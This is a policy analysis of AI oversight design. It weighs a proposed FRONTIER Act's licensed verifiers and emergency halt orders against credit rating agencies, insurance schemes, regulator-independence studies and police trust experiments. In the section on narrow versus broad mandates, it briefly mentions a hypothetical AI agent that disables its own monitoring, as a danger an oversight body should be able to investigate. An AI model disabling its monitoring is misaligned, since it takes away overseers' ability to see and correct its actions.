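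The bill's rules on conflicts of interest are incomplete. For the simpler yearly audits, it bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial stake in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. It leaves the details for IVOs, which have the more important job, to the under secretary. The regulations must cover disclosure of funding and require IVOs to audit their own independence, the same arrangement that worried California's Senate Judiciary Committee.

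### From a finding to a halt

Under the bill, an IVO can't stop a model. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary, who decides whether to issue an emergency order. The example below uses invented dates to illustrate the bill's several deadlines, and assumes that everyone takes most of the time allowed.

| Date | What happens | Limit |
|---|---|---|
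| 1 March | The IVO decides that the risk is imminent | none |
| 4 March | The IVO refers the case to the Secretary | 72 hours |
| 5 March | The Secretary serves a provisional order halting the model | none |
| 8 March | The Secretary sends Congress a copy | 3 days |
| 15 March | The developer applies for a hearing | 10 days after the order |
| 14 April | The Secretary decides the case after the hearing | 30 days after the application |
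| 16 April | The Secretary issues a final order | before the provisional order lapses on 19 April |
| 15 July | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | 90 days |

The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. Violating an order could bring a fine of $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully could face up to 10 years in prison.

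This process is much better than the one the government used against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. The Secretary would have to describe the danger in writing, say what would end the halt, and show the developer the information behind the order. At the hearing, the government would have to prove that it had enough evidence. The bill would also stop any official, including the president, from using another law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A repeat of the June order under export controls would be unenforceable if its purpose was to address such a risk, though officials might try to claim a different purpose.

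However, courts could hear only constitutional objections until there is a final order. A developer could then challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. A provisional order can last 45 days, compared with 18 for the Fable halt, so the Secretary could shut down a model for six weeks, let the order lapse, and never have to defend the evidence before a judge. The Secretary would also choose the officer who runs the hearing. Congress could close the gap in court review by allowing a quick review after the first week or two, while the halt stays in force.

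The bill doesn't require the Secretary to act on an IVO's warning, or even reply to it. State attorneys general can sign up to receive these warnings, so a Secretary who ignored one to help a favoured company could not count on keeping that secret. The attorneys general could also sue a developer that denied an IVO access, but they couldn't halt the model themselves. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own new duties on developers in areas such as audits. California's two laws would probably survive, because SB 813 is voluntary and AB 1405 regulates auditors. A bill that Illinois lawmakers passed in 2026 would be more vulnerable because it requires yearly audits.

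### Letting developers choose and pay

LawAI's main objection, which applies to nearly every version of the idea, is that developers would choose and pay their verifiers, as American companies do with their auditors and factories in Gujarat did with theirs. Credit rating agencies are a closer comparison because they also compete for clients and had a form of official approval.

Rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and for decades the borrowers have paid them to do it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to many securities built from risky mortgages, and those securities then collapsed. Demos' *Reforming the Rating Agencies* reports that Mary Schapiro, the incoming head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, said at her January 2009 confirmation hearing that payment by the borrower was central to the conflict of interest. Competition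 Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* reproduces a complaint from inside the industry that in some sectors the market "actually penalizes quality" by giving work to the agency with the easiest terms.

#### Does competition make it worse?

Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the credit rating business until a third agency, Fitch, grew into a serious competitor. Fitch gained more of the market in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared ratings across industries and over time. Where Fitch was stronger, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Those ratings were also less closely correlated with the interest rates investors demanded, and worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

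This weakens the case for regulatory markets, which rely on competition to improve verification. But Fitch may have gained market share in industries where something else was already pushing ratings up. In 2015, Kee-Hong Bae and colleagues found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they controlled for lasting differences between industries. So it is unsettled whether competition itself inflated ratings. Evidence that competition made ratings more accurate while borrowers were paying for them is harder to find.

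#### When the law creates the demand

The law professor Frank Partnoy offered another explanation in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), arguing that rating agencies were largely selling "regulatory licences". American rules allowed banks, pension funds and other investors to hold certain bonds, or hold them on better terms, only if an approved agency had rated them highly. Borrowers therefore needed the rating even if nobody believed it. The Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies* similarly blames regulation for putting a small group of agencies at the centre of the bond market.

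In simple terms, a certificate is worth

V = I + L

to the company that buys it, where I is the value of persuading customers and investors, and L is the value of satisfying the law. Suppose I is $5 million and L is $50 million. If a verifier becomes so lenient that people stop believing it, I falls to zero, but its certificates are still worth $50 million and it can go on selling them. Reputation disciplines a verifier only through I.

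In California L is close to zero, so an IVO would have to rely on its reputation, but few developers may want its services. In Connecticut L is modest. Under the FRONTIER Act L is large, because a leading developer must have an IVO and faces daily fines without one. The bill doesn't require a favourable report before release, but the developer would still prefer a verifier whose reports rarely lead to an emergency order.

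Once the law depends on a group of private certifiers, reforming them is hard. After the financial crisis, Congress tried to reduce the official role of credit ratings through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Partnoy (2017), in *What’s (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, judged that those reforms had failed and that regulators had thwarted Congress's intent. That is a reason to set the rules on payment before granting the first licence, while there are no established IVOs to oppose them.

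### How supporters reply

Fathom's Andrew Freedman and Hadfield, who support licensed verifiers, pointed out in Fortune (2026) that AI developers currently decide both what to disclose and what counts as passing their own tests. They argued that Boeing doesn't have the only say over whether an aircraft is ready to fly, and that drug companies don't approve their own trials. Even a somewhat conflicted verifier with full access could find things the public now has no way of learning. This is a good argument for having verifiers, but not for letting developers choose them.

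The more direct reply is that the state supervises the market, so a verifier that dropped below the official minimum to win clients could lose its licence. Inspections by the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, give this some support, since they seem to have made company accounts more credible even though companies still chose and paid their auditors. But the PCAOB inspects audits by a well-understood method, and it can fine an auditor without shutting it down. The bill doesn't give the under secretary a similar range of penalties for IVOs, although regulations might add some. Revoking a licence would also be a weak threat if verifiers were as few as large audit firms.

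Developers could also pay for verification without choosing their verifier. According to the California Assembly's analysis, Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework suggested government or pooled funding to keep evaluators independent of any one developer. Assigning verifiers at random, as in Gujarat, would go further. Because the FRONTIER Act has the developer "retain" its IVO, random assignment might require amending the bill, but regulations could probably arrange pooled payment. The bill would have Congress's auditor report every year on how independent the IVOs are, which might at least create pressure for such changes.

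### Making insurers responsible

LawAI would rather require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that overlooks a danger pays for the damage, so it has a direct reason to inspect carefully and charge dangerous developers more. In discussing fire insurance, LawAI adds that the owner of a fireproof house ignores the protection it gives the neighbours, while a company insuring the whole neighbourhood benefits from that protection.

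Suppose a thorough inspection costs $3 million and cuts a developer's yearly risk of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. An insurer that would have to pay out $1 billion saves an average of $10 million a year, so the inspection is worth its cost. An IVO with immunity would lose only its licence. If the licence is worth $50 million, the inspection saves the IVO an average of $500,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to do the extra work. If the catastrophe would cost society $1 trillion, the inspection is worth $10 billion a year to society, but the insurer would still spend no more than $10 million on it because it would pay out only $1 billion. Insurance therefore works best for damage that an insurer can afford to cover.

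Trout (2024) proposed a government programme for the larger disasters. Developers would have to pay a risk-based fee for each training run above a certain size, with computing power as a rough measure of risk. The formula avoids bargaining over the fee, but two models trained with the same amount of computing power may pose very different risks. Another version would make developers share liability for one another's catastrophes. The Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) suggested that this would lead developers to insure one another and watch their rivals for recklessness. It might also give them a shared interest in hiding an accident.

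The main practical problem is that insurers can't yet judge the risk. They don't know which models their clients run or whether the promised safeguards exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way of verifying clients' security. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have already asked regulators to let them limit cover for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Both accounts are mainly about businesses that use AI, but insuring the developer of a frontier model would probably be harder still. If Congress made insurance compulsory and no insurer would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban.

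Insurance and verification could work together, because an insurer needs someone to inspect the model and an IVO needs a client who wants to hear about problems. If the insurer chose and paid the IVO, the developer could no longer shop directly for a lenient one. The developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would be risking its own money.

### How much power a private body can hold

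The US Constitution limits how far Congress can let private bodies regulate. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of the coal industry set hours and wages for the rest, partly because businesses would have been regulating their own competitors. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) the Court upheld a revised system in which coal producers proposed prices and a government commission made the decision. In 2025 it also upheld a private company's role in helping to run a telephone subsidy, because that role was advisory and the Federal Communications Commission kept the final say.

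Letting private bodies enforce rules is more contentious than letting them advise. Congress gave a private authority the power to investigate and punish violations in horse racing, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission. One federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that this gave the authority too much power, while two others upheld the law. The Supreme Court told all three to reconsider in 2025.

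The FRONTIER Act mostly keeps IVOs on the safe side of this line. An official approves every part of an IVO's plan and can order a second assessment, only the Secretary can halt a model, and only government lawyers can sue for fines. California's first draft divided these roles less strictly, because a private certificate would have changed what injured people could recover in court and the attorney general couldn't have amended the certifier's plan. A coalition of campaign groups said this would privatise government authority. Each state's own constitution mostly governs how it delegates power, so a scheme that is lawful in Connecticut might be unlawful elsewhere.

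An IVO's legal position would be weaker if the under secretary's regulations made its recommended corrections binding without further review. A developer could then argue that a private company was writing rules for it, perhaps with advice from people who used to work for its rivals. The under secretary could avoid most of that risk by reviewing each disputed correction before it took effect, but would need technically skilled government staff to do so.

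## The cases compared: mandate, insulation and accountability

The nine cases involve twelve bodies. The table gives each body's highest power on the ladder, which rises from observing through publishing, referring, certifying and fining to stopping.

| Body | Highest power | Who appoints and can dismiss | Who pays | Who reviews its decisions | What damaged trust, or could |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
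| US Supreme Court | Stop, but others must enforce it | President and Senate appoint; only Congress can remove, by impeachment | Congress | No higher court | The *Dobbs* abortion ruling; rulings against each party in turn |
| PCAOB (company auditors' regulator) | Stop | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), at will | Listed companies, through a compulsory fee | SEC, then courts | The KPMG leak; the SEC's replacement of most of the board |
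| Gujarat's pollution auditors | Refer | Plants at first; a lottery in the experiment | Plants at first; a central pool in the experiment | State pollution board | Plants hiring their own auditors |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Stop | President, at will | Congress and company fees | Courts | Approval of Aduhelm; political control since 2025 |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Stop | President | Congress, partly from taxes on flying | Courts | The 737 MAX crashes |
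| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Publish | President, probably at will since 2026 | Congress | Nobody; its advice binds no one | Dismissal of two members |
| NASA's reporting system for pilots | Publish | NASA | Federal budget | Nobody; it makes no rulings | No known breach |
| Federal Reserve | Stop (banks) | President, but only for cause | Its own earnings | Courts, though hardly ever on interest rates | Nixon's pressure; the attempt to fire Lisa Cook |
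| Federal Trade Commission | Stop | President, at will since June 2026 | Congress, partly from merger fees | Courts | Dismissal of both Democratic commissioners |
| EU AI Office | Stop | European Commission | EU budget | EU courts | Little record yet; trade talks could |
| CAISI and AISI (government AI testers) | Publish | The government of the day | Taxpayers | Nobody | The order to CAISI to stop publishing |
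| Licensed AI verifiers | Certify | Developers hire; governments license | Developers | Licensing officials | No record yet; lenient verifiers could |

Polls have tracked public trust over several years only for the Supreme Court and the FDA. For the other bodies, the last column lists events that gave, or might give, outsiders reason to doubt them.

### Does coercion itself lower trust?

Seven of the twelve bodies can stop something, but the weaker ones have had trouble too. CAISI could only publish, and officials still silenced it. The FDA had the same power over drugs in 2026 as in 2024, yet confidence in its information fell by 14 points. The results in the last column seem to depend more on who controls a body than on how much power it has. But twelve bodies are a small sample, and several are well known because something went wrong. Criminologists have better evidence because they have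 run randomised trials with the police, who coerce people every day.

In Queensland, Australia, police stop drivers at random for breath tests. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012), in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, tested whether a fairer manner would change what drivers thought of the police. At 30 roadblocks chosen at random, officers gave the usual test, which took less than 20 seconds. At 30 others, they worked from a card, telling drivers that the stop was random, explaining why drink-driving worried the police, asking for drivers' views and thanking them. Police handed out 21,000 questionnaires and got 2,762 back, according to CrimeSolutions' *Queensland (Australia) Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*, a profile on a US Justice Department website.

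Drivers who had the longer conversation thought the stop was fairer. They were also more satisfied with the police, by 0.18 standard deviations. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a random driver from this group would be more satisfied than a random driver from the other group about 55% of the time. In the longer-conversation group, 17.4% said the stop had changed their view of the police, compared with 12.5% in the other group, but the answers don't show whether the change was for better or worse.

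Both groups had to stop and take the test, so the trial shows that the same coercion can leave people more satisfied or less satisfied. Measuring the effect of the coercion itself would have required a third group of drivers who were not stopped.

MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, tried the idea in Scotland and got the opposite result. They sorted the country's 20 road policing units into ten similar pairs and picked one from each pair at random. After a week of normal stops during the Christmas road safety campaign of 2013, officers in the chosen units got a card of key messages and a leaflet to give drivers. The other units carried on as before. Police gave out 12,431 questionnaires, and drivers returned 816.

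Compared with the other units, the chosen units' ratings fell by 0.19 points for fairness and 0.21 for satisfaction on the researchers' scales. Both results were significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than usual. Trust in the officers, trust in the police generally and belief in their legitimacy did not change significantly. All seven measures moved in the same direction, but they aren't separate pieces of evidence because they came from the same drivers.

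The gap arose mostly because ratings rose after the first week in the units that changed nothing, while ratings in the chosen units barely moved. Two of the unchanged units supplied 39% of all the replies, so something specific to them could explain much of the result. If the effect is real, MacQueen and Bradford suspect that the card made officers sound scripted or made stops longer. Scottish officers were already explaining themselves and trying to build rapport, and most drivers rated them highly. In Queensland the usual stop involved almost no conversation, so a script had more to add.

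An American trial comes closer to testing coercion itself, because some of its officers used less of it. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, gave 14 of 28 officers a five-day course in fair treatment. They randomly assigned the two groups to 120 high-crime stretches of street in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trained officers made many fewer arrests, and recorded crime on their streets fell by 14% relative to the others. Residents of those streets were less likely to think that police harassed people or used unnecessary force.

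But residents of the two sets of streets did not differ significantly in how legitimate they thought the police were. The trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 standard deviations or more, so it might have missed one the size of Queensland's. Officers outside the trial also did roughly 40% to 50% of the policing on the trained officers' streets, which would have diluted any effect.

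These trials don't support the idea that coercion must lower trust. They also suggest that an authority shouldn't expect courtesy alone to raise trust much, because its effects were small, absent or, in Scotland, possibly negative. The trials are a loose guide to AI oversight because an AI developer, unlike a driver, deals with the same regulator repeatedly, employs lawyers and can lose months of sales.

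The public sees the coercion but is not its target. Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues (2025), in *Damage control*, cite several studies in which citizens preferred strict regulators to lenient ones. Ordering a halt could therefore raise an oversight body's standing with the public while lowering it with the developer.

### Independence on paper and in practice

Fixed terms, limits on dismissal and a separate budget are supposed to let a regulator defy politicians. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, compared the legal and practical independence of 16 European regulators. They scored legal independence from the regulators' statutes, and practical independence from evidence such as how partisan appointments were, how much politicians influenced the regulators' budgets, and how often people moved between the regulator and politics.

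Differences in legal independence accounted for only about 5% of the differences in independence in practice. Germany's financial regulator was more independent than its statute suggested, and Sweden's was less so.

Sixteen regulators are too few to show how much legal independence increases independence in practice. If every increase in legal independence brought an equal increase in practice, the line relating the two scores would have a slope of 1. The estimated slope was 0.37, with a standard error of 0.43, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.55 to 1.3. The data are therefore compatible both with the law having no effect and with it having its full intended effect.

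Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, studied 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries. They treated a regulator as less independent in practice if its heads changed often, or left within six months of a change of government. Legal protection was again almost uncorrelated with independence in practice (0.03) before any adjustments. It did make a difference once they allowed for how firmly each country respected the rule of law and how many parties or institutions had to agree before the government could act.

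The effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in legal protection raised actual independence by about 0.2 points on the researchers' scale, while the same increase in the rule of law, roughly the gap between Spain and Britain, raised it by about 0.5. The effect of legal protection also deserves some caution because it appeared only after such adjustments and weakened when the researchers counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government.

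Hanretty and Koop estimate that Greece's financial regulator would have been as independent as Germany's only if Greece had become as law-abiding as Norway and given the regulator nearly the strongest legal protection in the sample. So legal protection probably helps, but it can't provide most of a regulator's independence. Lisa Cook has kept her seat at the Federal Reserve because she sued to block her dismissal and the president has so far complied with the courts' orders. Legal protection is still worth having, since legislators can rewrite a statute far more easily than they can change how politicians treat the law.

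A new AI oversight body may start out less independent of politicians than an older regulator. *De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) linked this kind of independence to a regulator's age, although Hanretty and Koop found no significant effect of age. Maggetti also found that the regulators most independent of industry were the most active in European networks of regulators, which gave them expertise and allies. AI testing institutes in different countries could help one another in the same way.

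An oversight body can be independent of politicians and still be too close to the companies it oversees. Gilardi and Maggetti describe a study of press coverage in 2006 and 2007 in which Britain's competition regulator came across as credible but its Swiss counterpart did not. Both were independent of politicians, but the Swiss regulator probably seemed less credible because people thought it was less independent of business. Many governments do little to protect regulators' independence from business. In a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, over half of regulators put no limits on where their professional staff could work before or after the job.

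It is also unclear how much independence improves results. LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) found that more independent competition agencies had no significant effect on inflation or foreign investment. These are indirect measures of a competition agency's work, since many other things affect them, but supporters of independence had predicted such effects.

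### What openness does for trust

Officials often assume that people will trust a regulator more if they can see how it decides. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2019), in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, tested this on 1,546 Dutch adults. Each person read about a regulator of schools, healthcare or financial markets. Some got only general information. Others learned about a decision on whether to punish an organisation or give it some leeway, and some of these also read how the regulator had reached the decision, why, or both.

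Learning about the decision raised trust in the schools and healthcare inspectorates but not in the financial regulator. Giving reasons raised trust more than other kinds of openness only for the schools inspectorate. The experiment had 15 combinations of regulator and text, and only about 100 people read each one, so it could easily have missed smaller differences.

Other research is just as mixed. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people accepted new school rules more readily when they read the reasons for them, but not when they read about the deliberations. In another experiment, information about how a local government made decisions increased trust in it. *Latent transparency and trust in government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin, 2020) reports two experiments whose results went against the researchers' expectations, and concludes that the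 popular belief in transparency needs more critical examination.

A regulator can also publish its findings about companies. *Regulators as guardians of trust*, an experiment with 5,303 people in the Netherlands, found that such disclosures modestly increased trust in the industry, though the effect depended on the circumstances. An AI body that publishes its test results might therefore increase trust in AI companies, which would be good only if the companies deserved it.

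Openness seems to matter more after a failure. Aleksovska and colleagues showed 1,568 Danish adults media allegations that a regulator had been too strict or too lenient. They varied whether the regulator stayed silent, made an excuse, justified its conduct, apologised, or promised to fix the problem. Responding generally worked better than staying silent, and justifications and promises to fix the problem worked best. Admitting responsibility did not seem to be what persuaded people. The results varied with the kind of regulator and the kind of failure.

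All these experiments measure how people react to a short text, usually without an opposing argument. After a real halt, the public would also hear from the developer and its customers. The evidence is still good enough to advise an AI body against staying silent, and it gives some support to publishing reasons for its decisions. It gives much less support to the idea that publishing minutes of every meeting would increase trust.

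### Design choices and their costs

#### A narrow or a broad mandate

Outsiders can tell whether a body is doing its job when its mandate is narrow, but a broad mandate risks leaving failure undefined. Gilardi and Maggetti give the example of Britain's Financial Services Authority, which had more than 2,500 staff and regulated most of the country's financial industry. It was independent in law and in practice, but it failed to prevent the 2008 financial crisis, and the government decided to break it up. Gilardi and Maggetti put much of the blame for such failures on unclear objectives.

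The EU AI Office has a similar problem because it promotes innovation as well as enforcing the law. But a body limited to biological weapons, for example, would have no authority to investigate an AI agent that disabled its own monitoring. Lawmakers could let the body inspect almost anything related to safety but order a halt only on a few listed grounds. Developers would then know what could stop a product, and the body could still notice unforeseen dangers.

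#### One body, or a separate finder and enforcer

People speak more freely to a body that can't punish them, as pilots do when reporting to NASA. But an enforcer can ignore what a separate investigator tells it. The NTSB waited half a century for the automatic train-stopping systems it had recommended.

Which arrangement stops more dangerous models depends on how much candour the separation buys and how often the enforcer acts. Suppose a separate finder identifies 80% of dangerous models because developers are open with it, but the enforcer acts on only 70% of its warnings. Together they stop 56%. A single body that finds only 65%, because developers tell it less, does better if it always acts. But if the enforcer acts on 90% of warnings, the separate bodies stop 72%. (These numbers are invented.)

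A body that investigates but does not enforce therefore needs some way to make the enforcer respond. The NTSB is entitled to a reasoned reply within 90 days. Adding a similar duty to reply to the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on licensed verifiers, would add little burden.

#### Fixed triggers or discretion

A fixed trigger is a rule such as "no release if the model completes half of these attack tasks". It applies equally to every company, and it protects the oversight body from political pressure because officials can't change a threshold set by law. Discretion lets officials respond to dangers that the rule's writers missed. Gujarat's pollution board used its discretion well when it chose which plants to inspect. But a government could also use discretion to punish one company or spare another.

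Triggers also depend on precise measurement. Suppose a model succeeds 45% of the time and the limit is 50%. With 40 attempts, it would reach the limit by luck in about a third of tests. With 400, that would happen in 2% or 3%. More attempts cost more money, and they don't help if the tasks are a poor guide to real attacks or if the developer has trained the model on similar ones.

A sensible compromise is to let the trigger start a review and leave the decision to officials. They would have to explain in writing why they halted a model or let it go ahead. A company's friends in government could still influence the decision, but they couldn't prevent the review.

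#### Secrecy or published reasons

Secrecy can make companies more candid, and it keeps dangerous details from people who would misuse them. But it can also hide favours, so outsiders can't tell whether the PCAOB's better inspection results reflect better audits or a more lenient regulator.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to an AI company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, with a summary or redacted version for the public. The company would have a formal chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. That limit is hard to enforce because a company will naturally present its disagreements as corrections. Publishing a list of the changes made after the company saw the draft would help, even if some entries were vague. The auditor should also be able to object publicly if the company removes something merely because it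 is embarrassing.

### Where the analogies weaken

#### Few developers

Only six companies signed the White House's safety accord in September 2026, so an auditor working for frontier developers will have very few clients. Enron brought in about 0.6% of Arthur Andersen's revenue, but an AI verifier with three equal clients would lose a third of its income if one left. Pooled payment can reduce the pressure to keep each client. But with so few developers to oversee, a body that makes a handful of large decisions a year still can't show statistically that it treats companies alike, as a tax office or a traffic police force could.

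#### Immature measurement

Police, drivers and courts mostly accept the result of a breath test, but AI tests are trusted far less. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its results apply more widely, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad results. They want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has picked. That would make audits more independent, but two honest auditors could then reach different conclusions about the same model, and outsiders might take the disagreement as a sign of bias or incompetence.

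#### Fast change

Unlike a pill, an AI model can change after it has been reviewed, so Brundage and colleagues want automatic checks between full audits. These checks would permanently connect the auditor to the developer's systems, which would give hackers another way in. They would also keep the two organisations' staff in constant contact, which is how inspectors come to see things the company's way. Yearly inspections of company auditors carry less of either risk.

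#### Access and staff

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that developers usually give outside testers access under private contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence when a test happens, what it covers and what the testers may publish. A law can replace those contracts with a right of entry, as the EU's has, but it can't so easily supply people who understand what they find. A waiting period between working for a developer and auditing one is standard advice, but in a field this small it could exclude many of the best candidates. Hiring them straight away is also risky. CAISI's new head lost his job in April 2026, by one account partly because he had worked at Anthropic.

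#### National security secrecy

Older institutions usually show their evidence eventually. The Supreme Court publishes opinions, the NTSB publishes accident reports, and experts on the FDA's advisory committees question drug companies in public. In AI, the most convincing evidence of danger may be a working method of attack, which no responsible government would publish. Officials could use the same secrecy to conceal a weak case, and outsiders could not tell from the June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 whether they had.

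Judges, or congressional staff with security clearances, could examine such evidence in private and say publicly whether it supported the decision. Courts already handle some classified cases this way, so it is probably the best option. It would be less persuasive to other governments, which would still have to take American officials' word for what the evidence showed.
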